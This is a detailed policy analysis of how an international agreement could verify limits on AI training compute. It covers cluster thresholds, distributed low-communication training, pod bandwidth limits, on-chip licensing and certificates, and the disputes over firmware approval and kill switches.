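A strict ban at 16 chips would be far more burdensome than monitoring, though its effect on inference, the use of trained models, would depend on how the rule defined a cluster. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for one copy of a trillion-parameter model at 8-bit precision, with some room to spare. A popular service needs many copies, but these can answer different users without communicating. If the rule counted chips together only when they shared a fast network, Site A could continue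 as 256 separate groups of 16. If it counted all the chips in a building together, the operator would need 256 buildings. Counting by building is therefore practical for monitoring but not for a ban.

The safety argument for a low limit is that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous system. If the limit is too low, society loses some useful research but can raise it later, whereas setting it too high may be an irreversible mistake. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaks of sensitive information. They still think the plan is worthwhile if there is even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is much smaller, or expects warning signs to appear in time, would reasonably choose a higher limit.

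The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 offers some support for starting with a limit that verifiers can check, since it left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. A similar approach to chips might require owners to declare clusters above 16 H100-equivalents but reserve continuous monitoring for those above, say, 1,000. Scientists with a few servers would then face paperwork and occasional visits instead of continuous monitoring. But 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two weeks, so the visits would have to be frequent or operators would have to keep records for inspectors to check afterwards.

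## Stopping clusters under the limit from training together

A cap on each cluster gives developers a reason to own more clusters. Under a cap of 1,024 chips, a company with ten sites like Site A could run forty clusters. The cap would do little to limit the company's largest model unless something stopped the clusters from training it together.

Until recently, the main obstacle to training one model across separate clusters was the usual training method. Each group of chips trains a copy of the model, and after every step all the groups must average their updates before any can start the next. For the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, each 140-gigabyte exchange takes about 45 seconds at MIRI's 25 gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary broadband speed, it would take about three hours.

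A large run needs many of these exchanges. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) in this way over 60-megabit connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of about 235,000 updates would take eight days. A rule could treat slow links as a reliable boundary between clusters as long as developers trained like this, but newer methods have made that boundary much weaker.

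### How training can work with fewer exchanges

In low-communication training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps before the groups combine their overall changes. Google DeepMind applied the idea to language models in 2023 as DiLoCo, with up to 500 steps between exchanges and only a small loss in performance. Developers can also compress the changes by sending only the largest ones and rounding them heavily. Each group saves what it left out and adds it to a later exchange.

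The effect on the 70-billion-parameter example is large. Suppose that each step takes ten seconds and that the groups stop work during an exchange:

share of time spent computing = time between exchanges ÷ (time between exchanges + time to exchange)

If the chips exchanged changes after every step at 100 megabits per second, they would compute for about 0.1 per cent of the time. If they instead exchanged changes once every 100 steps and compressed them a hundredfold, each exchange would take under two minutes, and the chips would compute for about 90 per cent of the time.

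The drawback is that the copies diverge while they train separately, and an average of several good models can be worse than any of them. This loss grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the pattern continued, a run across 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a run in one place. No one has tested it at close to that scale.

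Early versions also made every group wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google system that removes this restriction. Each group keeps training while a central program merges the work of whichever groups have reported, giving more weight to those that have processed more data. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single synchronised system used 40 per cent of its capacity for useful work, compared with 86 per cent for sixteen independent groups. In much smaller, real training runs, the models performed about as well as ones trained normally.

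Google's purpose was to keep very large runs going when hardware fails, so rule-makers should expect these methods to improve even if nobody is trying to get round a cap.

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most research had compared how well the models predict text and paid little attention to how they perform on practical tasks after further training. Google's experiments and the largest run over the internet have since filled part of this gap.

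### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by volunteers who pool their chips over the internet, with nobody in overall control, from training by large companies that link several of their own data centres.

The largest volunteer training run described as of March 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compare this run with INTELLECT-1, a run from 2024.

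| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Size of run | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Most groups at once | 14, with eight H100s each | 20, with at least eight B200s each |
| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 30 |
| Time per exchange | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time spent computing | 82% | 94.5% |

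Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models differ in their data and training methods. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it doesn't show that Covenant-72B has reached the frontier.

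Under MIRI's draft, the run would have needed approval, but it reached only about half the level at which training is prohibited. Eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips have the computing capacity of about 18 H100s, so each participant's chips would also have counted as a covered cluster on their own. The run is good evidence that large models can be trained over slow links, but weaker evidence that this works with clusters below MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

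At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and they could join or leave as they liked. This is a problem for a rule that puts duties on operators, because each participant operated only a small part of the whole and the coordinators may have owned no chips. Drafters could make whoever coordinates a joint run responsible for declaring it.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest ordinary runs. Their computing power was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found achieved 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a little over half of Site A's speed at 40 per cent of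 its peak.

Two precedents suggest how large such networks could grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a speed that could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that networks might grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but won't reach the frontier this decade.

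That forecast is much less reassuring about governments evading a treaty than about volunteers. Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to limit the size of these runs soon, so the main constraint is the number of chips. A government that had kept 100,000 chips off its declaration would already have them, without needing to recruit volunteers.

### Large sites joined by fibre

Companies can link large data centres without low-communication methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical ten-gigawatt training run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States. About 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre would connect the sites at six petabits per second, 240,000 times the speed in MIRI's definition. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at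 most five days.

A cap on each building would therefore be a minor inconvenience to a company with enough money. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough electricity, because linked sites are more complicated to run and need permits in several places, but a cap could change that preference.

A rule could cover this kind of division fairly easily. Each site in the example would use at least 300 megawatts, so none would be hard to find, and the fibre would need permits, contractors and optical equipment. A regulator could require operators to declare every dedicated link between data centres and could count the sites at both ends as one cluster. The rule would also have to cover fast links leased from telecoms companies, since those need no new construction.

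### The gap in MIRI's first definition

Small groups of chips on ordinary connections are a harder problem, and MIRI's original draft left a gap here. The draft banned training across several such groups, but an inspector who found one group could not easily have proved that it was working with others. The drafters had relied on slow connections to make such training impractical.

Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to test that assumption. As Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, explains, the simulator starts with the computation the chips perform and reduces it for each kind of loss:

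useful computation = computation performed × share left after infrequent exchanges × share left after compression × share left after combining many copies

Infrequent exchanges reduce the value by 2 to 10 per cent in the cases that Rahman modelled, and compression reduces it by about 1 per cent. Combining many copies is much more damaging and can reduce it by 10 to 85 per cent.

A further adjustment accounts for memory, because a small group of chips can hold only a small model. Training a small model for a very long time is less effective than using the same computation to train a larger one. Splitting a larger model among several groups avoids this problem but makes training less efficient in other ways.

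Rahman estimates that under MIRI's original definition, someone could reach the draft's prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware that nobody had to register. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take $31 million of hardware and produce a model about as good as one trained efficiently with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law on frontier models, the hardware would cost $3.8 billion, and the model would only match one trained efficiently with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The gap was most serious at the low levels that MIRI's draft was written to control, while combining small clusters looks like a very expensive way to compete at the frontier.

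The estimates assume that a violator would be willing to train for up to two years. Rahman bases this on a formula for the longest run worth doing, after which a later run with better technology would overtake it:

longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

At present rates this gives about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the agreement hardware would improve by 6 per cent a year and software by 50 per cent a year, while spending would grow by 3 per cent a year, which gives 740 days. According to Rahman, violators could pass the thresholds even in six months.

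These figures are rough. The experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 groups and models of up to 16 billion parameters, and the simulator extends them to models up to 300 times larger and to 250 times as many groups. Some assumptions favour the violator, such as an unlimited supply of good training text. Others underestimated what a violator could do. When the Covenant-72B results appeared, Rahman raised the simulator's standard compression from 16-fold to 150-fold. Because one experiment can change an important input this much, a government that used such a model to set limits would need to rerun it often.

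### Adding a test of memory

The original definition of a covered cluster measured only computing speed. Memory limits how large a model each group of chips can hold, so chips with a lot of memory for their speed were especially useful for training in small groups. In April 2026 MIRI added a memory test, and a set of chips now counts as a covered cluster if it exceeds either the computing speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes.

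The effect on the number of chips allowed below the line depends on the model of chip.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Allowed by the speed test alone | Allowed by both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| A100 (larger version) | 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 107 | 13 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 7 | 6 |

The H200 computes as fast as an H100 but has 76 per cent more memory, so the new test cuts the number of H200s an owner could keep undeclared by almost half. At the speeds assumed earlier, the remaining nine would need about three and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP instead of two. The limit for the B200 barely changes because the chip's high speed already limited owners to seven. It would stay at seven for the B200s that NVIDIA sells with about 180 gigabytes of usable memory, so the rule should specify whether to count installed or usable memory.

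The test also closes most of the gap for the H20, the slower chip that NVIDIA designed for China.

Rahman estimates that the change cuts the largest model an unregistered group can hold from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many groups to produce a model of the same quality. MIRI's announcement says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman's full report, published a month later, gives an increase of roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The later figure is more specific and seems safer to use.

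The number of groups probably matters more than the cost. A government or a rich company could pay 50 per cent more, but five times as many sites would need far more premises, purchases and technicians, any of which might lead an investigator to the rest. Rahman recommends four measures, including the memory test.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
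| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory test | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A register is particularly useful here because training across small groups of chips is inefficient, so a violator needs more chips and is more likely to be caught by these checks. With connections of 100 megabits per second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much as in a single cluster. Rahman also recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits to suspected sites, because newer training methods can continue after losing some groups of chips. These are one researcher's judgements, and no inspectorate has tried the measures against a real case.

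Rahman expects the memory test to place little burden on legitimate users, since a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes. The burden is greater with newer hardware. Two eight-chip H200 servers were exactly at the old limit, but their 2,256 gigabytes of memory now make them a covered cluster. A laboratory that bought them to run large models for its own staff would have to declare them and accept monitoring. A single server with eight B200s exceeds both limits.

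The definition also needs to make clear which memory counts. MIRI's announcement sets the new limit in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked type used in data-centre chips, but the amended definition refers to "accelerator memory", which could include the cheaper memory in graphics cards. Some workstation cards have 96 gigabytes of the cheaper type, so 14 of them would exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit if that memory counts, but not if only high-bandwidth memory does. Memory per chip has also been rising with each generation, so a fixed limit will cover groups of fewer and fewer chips, and a regulator should decide whether it wants that.

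### The bandwidth limit that export rules dropped

American export rules once tried to control joint training by restricting how fast chips could exchange data. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded both a computing speed equal to a TPP of 4,800 and a total data rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. The reasoning was that fast chips with slow links would be useful individually but hard to combine into a large training cluster.

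Because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, NVIDIA could comply by reducing either one. It made versions of the A100 and H100 for China, called the A800 and H800. These computed at full speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers arranged the work so that the chips computed while data was in transit.

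In October 2023, the department removed the bandwidth limit, so a data-centre chip above the speed limit needed a licence however slow its links were. It also added a test of performance relative to chip size, meant to prevent further workarounds. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites analysts who estimate that more than a million deliberately downgraded NVIDIA chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. Their estimate doesn't separate chips with slower links from other reduced versions.

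This episode shows that when a rule applies only to hardware that exceeds two limits, a manufacturer can escape it by reducing whichever specification matters less to customers. MIRI's memory test avoids this problem because exceeding either limit is enough to trigger it. The speed limit was also far too high to prevent training. Even the reduced rate of 400 gigabytes per second is 128 times the speed in MIRI's definition of a cluster.

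### Limiting what leaves a group of chips

A much stricter limit might work if it applied to groups of chips instead of individual ones. Scher and Thiergart propose arranging a data centre into "pods" whose chips communicate at full speed with each other but very slowly with anything outside. The operator could then run trained models in each pod but not combine the pods for a large training run.

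This works because a pod that answers users' questions only has to receive and send text, while a pod helping to train a model has to send changes to the model's parameters, which is much more data. Scher and Thiergart use the example of a pod of 128 H100s and Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters.

| Activity | Data into or out of the pod |
|---|---|
| Answering users in text | 85 kilobytes per second |
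| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13 megabytes per second |
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes per second |

The figure for ordinary training comes from sending two bytes for each parameter, about 810 gigabytes in total, every 6.2 seconds. The figure for text is based on the assumption that the pod reads about 40,000 tokens per second, at 17 bits per token. The middle figure would apply if developers exchanged changes a hundredth as often and compressed them a hundredfold.

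Scher and Thiergart suggest a bandwidth limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction. This is enough for text but would make even low-communication training about 100 times slower, so a run that should take a month would take more than eight years.

They made these estimates in 2024, and the margin has held up so far. Covenant-72B trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed the data roughly 146-fold, which together reduced communication by at most about 4,400-fold, less than the 10,000-fold they allowed for. They also considered giving each pod a different part of one very large model, so that pods would exchange intermediate results instead of parameter changes. With 128 pods, the limit would hold training to 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression made this 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1.

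These calculations partly answer a common objection. Ansari reports that some researchers consider limits on networking "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now use a hundredth of the bandwidth it once did. That is a strong argument against limits based on ordinary training, such as 25 gigabits per second, but training methods would have to improve much more to get around a limit set just above what text needs. Ansari also cites a broader objection, that AI computing is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require controlling all distributed computing. The pod limit doesn't resolve this objection because it works only at sites where inspectors can see the equipment.

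A permanent limit of one megabit per second would also make a site almost unusable, since loading Llama 3.1 into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that allows full speed at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. These openings would be of little use for training, because at Llama's pace each pod would complete about 28,000 steps between them, far more than the 500 steps between synchronizations in DiLoCo's main experiments. But the verifier would have to control how often the switch opened, because more frequent openings would weaken the limit.

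Pod size is the other important choice. At the speeds assumed earlier, 128 H100s working alone could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months but would need 25 years for 10²⁶. Pods of 128 would therefore prevent frontier training but would not enforce MIRI's much lower limit. Smaller pods would restrict training further but would also make running large models less efficient.

### Checking the cables at Site A

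Site A would have 32 pods, each with 128 chips in 16 servers. If every server has eight fast network ports, an inspector would need to confirm that all 128 ports in a pod lead to equipment inside that pod and that the only route out passes through the limited link. The inspector would have to do the same for the separate networks that servers use for storage and management.

Tracing the site's 4,096 fast connections at one minute each would take about 68 hours. After that, seals and cameras could show whether anyone had changed the wiring, and an inspector could check a sample of the connections on occasional visits. The inspector would not need to see the operator's code, data or models, which is a big advantage when the two sides are rivals. The inspector would also need some assurance about the network equipment, because a device sold as slow might be capable of higher speeds.

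Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years. Operators could install it around existing chips, and most of the equipment would need only small changes to current technology. Inspectors and physical security would add to the cost. Each pod might need shielding against radio signals, for example, because a wireless link as fast as a 5G phone's could carry enough data for training.

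If the limit is set well, it should have little effect on legitimate text services. But one megabyte, about the size of a detailed picture, would take eight seconds to leave a pod, and all 128 chips would share that link. Operators might need to run image, audio and video services in separate, more closely supervised pods. Alternatively, the limit could apply only to data leaving the pod, so that models could still accept pictures and recordings but would reply in text. Researchers who need more than 128 chips for permitted training would have to get the verifier to open the switch.

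Changes in how developers train models also weaken interconnect limits. In reinforcement learning, many chips generate text from which the model then learns, and that text could pass through the limited link. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run over the internet, used four times as much computing power to generate text as to update the model. Scher and Thiergart accept that interconnect limits would not prevent such work from using most of a site's chips. The pods could receive new versions of the model only when the switch opened, which would probably slow reinforcement learning somewhat. That delay would hardly affect a developer who generated a large set of training text once and used it elsewhere.

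The limit is also easy to reverse. This helps if governments later decide that larger training runs are safe, but it means a country that leaves an agreement could quickly restore its full network.

### Building the limit into chips

A limit inside the chip would be harder to remove and would need fewer visits. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a version called a fixed set, in which each chip can communicate at high speed only with a predetermined group of others. If Site A's chips came in sets of 128, a faster cable between two sets would not speed up communication between them.

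O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the links between chips and other network components. This could give a verifier evidence of how many chips are connected and, if a rule required it, stop operators from connecting more. It would also help operators protect their models from theft.

Rahman argues that fixed sets would directly block the exchanges that training across small groups depends on, but they would do so only if they also restricted slow communication. Low-communication training was designed to work without fast links, so a chip feature that restricted only fast links would repeat the mistake of the 2022 export rule. A fixed set would need a strict limit on all data leaving the group, including data that passes through each server's ordinary processors.

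Such features would take longer to introduce than new network equipment. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes secure mechanisms that could be added to AI accelerators. One version would put a separate processor beside the chip, inside a case that detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding this to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. They expect new chips with stronger built-in security to take two to five years, including the time needed for them to make up most of the world's supply.

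Maintenance would be a problem for operators. If about four of Site A's chips failed each week, as assumed earlier, someone would have to authorise each replacement to join its set. Protective cases could also slow repairs, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large site. If each chip's case raised one false alarm every ten years, an illustrative rate, Site A would have about one a day. A workable scheme would need spare chips approved in advance and a quick way to clear false alarms.

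Manufacturers are still producing chips without these features. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider methods that work on existing hardware especially valuable, and think designs that require major changes to the chip are less promising. Rahman adds that low-communication training can combine different makes and generations of chip in one run. A government that introduced fixed sets would still need to register older chips, because their owners could use them alongside newer ones for as long as they worked.

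## Requiring approved software on the chips

The simplest reason to require approved software is to protect any limit that firmware enforces. Approved software could also record what each chip does. The benefit to a verifier would depend on which software the rule covers.

### From firmware to training code

A training job at Site A uses several layers of software. Firmware runs on the chip itself from the moment it powers on. The driver and operating system run on each server's ordinary processors and send programs and data to the chips. A scheduler decides which of the 4,096 chips work on which job. The developer specifies the model, the data and the method in the training code.

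| Layer | What a verifier could learn | What a rule could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Operations performed and data exchanged | Networking outside a permitted group, or use without a licence |
| Driver and operating system | Which programs and data go to each chip | Jobs that the operator hasn't declared |
| Scheduler | How many chips work on each job, and for how long | A single job on too many chips |
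| Training code | The model, data and training method | Forbidden methods |

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data exchanged with other chips. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but weak against determined cheats, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and they are accessible through the firmware.

A rule about the scheduler would be easy to write but also easy to evade. If the limit were 1,024 chips per job, Site A's operator could start four jobs of that size and let them exchange updates. A verifier would learn the most from the training code, but developers change it often and treat it as a trade secret.

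Approving a driver prevents very little by itself, because permitted and forbidden models both need matrix arithmetic and the same driver sends it to the chips. Approval is useful mainly if the approved version has a feature the ordinary one lacks, such as a limit on networking or a way of recording jobs.

### Recording each job

Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which the chips keep these records themselves. It begins with secure boot, which allows a chip to start up only with firmware and an operating system that carry a digital signature it accepts. Normally only the chip's maker can produce that signature. The accepted software would include the record-keeping, and the servers' main processors would need secure boot too. Owners can often switch secure boot off. A firmware update could remove that option, although some makers who tried this left flaws that attackers could exploit.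 The verifier would also need attestation to confirm what software each chip had started.

Suppose Site A's operator wants to fine-tune a model on 1,024 chips for ten days. When it loads the job, the operator declares whether the chips will train a model or run a finished one, and which parts of memory will hold the model's weights, the training data and any users' data. The operator doesn't have to describe the code, because the system software can read it.

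The system software then compares the declaration with what the chips do. During training, for example, chips repeatedly combine their changes to the weights. If the operator declared that the chips would only answer users' questions, this activity would suggest that the declaration was false. The software can run these checks itself or sign a log for the verifier to test later.

The tests don't have to expose trade secrets. Confidential Computing, a feature of some recent chips, lets an agreed program process encrypted data from several parties without revealing any party's data to the others. The verifier might learn only whether the job passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this technology to run confidential AI safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

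At the end, the chips sign a certificate identifying the code and data used to produce the model. It could also include the model's score on a required safety test.

### Finding certificates that an operator withholds

An operator could run a forbidden job and delete its certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to detect or deter this, and a verifier could combine them.

Each chip could keep a count of its certificates that can only go up, for example by burning tiny fuses. If a chip reports 212 certificates and the operator hands over 211, one is missing. The verifier sends a new random number with each request, and the chip includes it in the signed answer, so the operator cannot reuse an old answer.

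A chip could instead keep its certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The verifier would give the chip a password at start-up and ask for it later. If the chip no longer had the password, someone must have restarted it, and certificates might be missing. This needs no special storage, but the verifier would have to collect the certificates before each restart, including restarts for repairs and many updates.

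The verifier could also check whether the certificates account for all the time the chips were available:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours in the period − chip-hours on certificates

Site A has about 2.95 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its certificates covered 90 per cent of them, the other 295,000 could reach MIRI's prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP, at 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation. An honest operator would have the same gap if a tenth of its chips had been idle, so the verifier would need separate evidence of idle time, such as readings from electricity meters on the racks.

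Offline licensing would discourage withholding certificates, because chips would have to send them in regularly and would slow down unless the verifier confirmed receipt. Ansari describes a RAND design in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. At that rate, Site A would still have the capacity of 41 H100s, more than twice MIRI's threshold for monitoring, so an agreement with such a low threshold would need a larger reduction.

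These methods work only if every chip on a job runs the approved software. Otherwise, an operator could connect altered chips to approved ones and use them for unrecorded work. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips check one another's credentials before working together, and that each certificate list every chip in the cluster. This would prevent approved chips from working with altered ones, but a separate group of undeclared chips could still run without producing any certificates.

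### Misdescribed jobs and non-AI work

An operator could also make a forbidden model look like the product of permitted training. It might train the model on undeclared chips, hide the finished weights in a file labelled as training data, and then declare a job whose code copies those weights into place.

Baker and colleagues would counter this by checking the structure of the code. Most training repeats a simple step:

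new weights = old weights + a simple function of the gradients so far

A gradient measures how the model's error on a batch of data would change if each weight changed slightly. The verifier could require the operator to divide its code into separate functions for computing the error, computing the gradients and updating the weights. It could then rerun parts of the job with each function isolated from the others, so that the function that updates the weights could not read values hidden in the data. An operator who wanted to cheat would have to do so in the code that runs the model and computes its error, so the verifier could concentrate on that code. Developers might need to submit a second version of their code, because code written for speed may not separate cleanly into these functions.

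This would make cheating harder but not impossible. Baker and colleagues write that even with trustworthy system software, verifiers still lack a reliable general way to identify the code, model and data when an operator tries to disguise them. Until someone solves this problem, certificates will be better at catching careless or low-effort violations than violations by a state with skilled engineers.

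Work other than AI needs separate rules because it doesn't follow the same formula. Suppose Site A rents 256 chips to a weather service. The service could move its simulation to ordinary processors, but that might be slow. It could let the verifier see the code and data, which would be reasonable for a public weather forecast but not for secret weapons research. For a confidential simulation, the verifier could pick a few saved stages at random and rerun the steps between them on secure equipment. A rule could require this check only above a certain number of chip-hours, since designing a test for every small scientific job would take a lot of work.

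### MIRI's list of permitted techniques

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, restricts training methods instead of system software. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. The draft defines methods broadly to include a model's architecture, the algorithm that updates its weights, and how developers prepare its data and divide the work among chips. Prompting a finished model doesn't count, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

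A developer who tried a new training algorithm on chips with approved firmware would comply with a secure-boot rule but could violate MIRI's list. A developer could also use a listed algorithm on chips whose firmware hid half of the chips' work. Scher and colleagues want the list partly because a new method in a declared run would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. System software can't provide that evidence unless it also records the training code.

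The list could complicate ordinary engineering. If several servers failed during a run at Site A, an engineer might divide the work differently among the remaining chips, which would change a regulated method. The draft partly solves this by letting the technical body approve a set of small changes in advance. The operator would report any of these changes it made.

Inspectors would read the code before a run, but the operator could then run different code. The draft relies on monitoring and on copies of the model that inspectors can request during training. Certificates would help by linking the code that inspectors read to the code that the chips ran, so it makes sense to use both approaches. Scher and colleagues support developing such on-chip checks but would not depend on them yet. They point out that owners of chips at unknown locations could choose not to update their firmware.

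### A separate processor beside the chip

It is difficult to put security checks on AI chips because their makers have commercial reasons to favour speed, and some hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the checks to a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-detecting case. The group's interim report had already proposed this processor, and the design is known as FlexHEG.

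All data and instructions going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could count operations, encrypt data, or block a job that broke a rule. Guarantee processors on different chips could combine their records, so a developer could prove that a model took fewer than a set number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure.

If someone tried to open the case, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys. Owners could also set this circuit to disable the AI chip permanently by burning fuses. It would have no connection that let anyone trigger it remotely. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival states can examine it.

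The rules would be in software, so the parties could change them as AI developed. The chip's owner alone or a group of states together could set them. The parties could also require a firmware update, for example every three months, and the guarantee processor would stop the chip if the owner didn't install it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both hardware that makers would build into new chips and hardware that owners could add to existing ones. One design repurposes the network card, which would be easier to install, but a device at a server's network connection cannot monitor what the eight chips inside exchange with each other. Baker and colleagues note that those internal links carry terabytes per second and often use proprietary technology, so monitoring them would require changes to some of the most advanced parts of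 the server. Site A would need 512 devices to monitor its network connections, but 4,096 to monitor every chip separately.

FlexHEG was still at the research stage in 2026. In April, Ansari judged it plausible but noted that it had no working prototype, and found no published answer to how much a chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor. Ansari also describes an alternative that spreads the security over about 10,000 tiny circuits on the AI chip, each of which would stop part of the chip if its licence ran out. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits instead of one processor, but no single enclosure would protect them.

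Funding has been small for a hardware project. Baker and colleagues report that FlexHEG research received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and they expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider group of chip features. A 2024 estimate said that ideal versions of chip-based governance would take two to five years. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

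Treaty proposals reflect this uncertainty. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026, seven include on-site inspectors, four include checks on the chip, four include kill switches and three include licensing through firmware. Inspectors can start with existing technology, so it makes sense to treat the chip features as a way to reduce inspectors' visits later.

### The approver's work

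Today the chip's maker decides which software to sign, which may be good enough for domestic regulation. In an agreement between the United States and China, neither government could assume that the other's chip makers were independent. Baker and colleagues suggest cancelling the maker's key and giving a verifier the authority to sign. Another option is to require signatures from both the maker and the verifier, so that neither could introduce software alone, though either could block an update.

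The approver would also need to understand the software it was signing. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues think the approver's task would be more manageable than checking all of Linux. A hypervisor, the software that separates programs sharing a machine, can have only tens of thousands of lines and can provide protection even if the operating system above it is compromised. An operating system used only for AI work could also leave out many features. The approver could therefore check a small core very thoroughly and spend less time on the rest.

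The approver would still have many releases to review. Suppose five makers each had three generations of chip in use and issued new firmware and a new driver for each generation every quarter. That would be 120 releases a year, in addition to software for the main processors and network cards. A rule that covered only NVIDIA's chips would be much easier to run, but it would encourage operators to buy from other makers.

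Security patches cannot wait for an ordinary review. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024, about one a week, in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security technology. If each patch took a month to approve, attackers could exploit known flaws at every site that was waiting. Operators could instead install an urgent patch once the maker had signed it, and the approver could have seven days to review it. Under an agreement between rival states, this exception could let a maker slip in a forbidden change, so operators might have to pause large jobs until the review was done.

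The approver must also withdraw old versions. Otherwise an operator could reinstall one with a known flaw and use the flaw to turn off the record-keeping. A fixed deadline for updating would prevent this, but it should give operators time to finish long training runs or save them and restart.

Chips without usable secure boot are the most expensive problem. Even a recent model could join this group if someone found a serious flaw in the code that the maker writes permanently into the chip. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. At the same price, replacing the chips at Site A alone would cost about $123 million.

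Replacing old chips would be unreasonable if cheaper methods could control them. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that separate monitoring devices might verify chips without built-in security, but leave open whether they would work in every case. Operators could also keep old chips in small pods with limited network links. If no method gave enough assurance, MIRI's draft would require the operator to switch the chips off. A domestic rule could probably exempt older chips until they wore out, as long as the operator declared them.

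### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

NVIDIA can already sign firmware for chips that other people own, but the owners usually decide whether to install it. A rule that made chips stop working without a recent update or licence would remove that choice. Whoever held the signing key could disable a hospital's computers or a rival country's data centres by not issuing the next update or licence, and anyone who stole the key might be able to install harmful software on all the chips.

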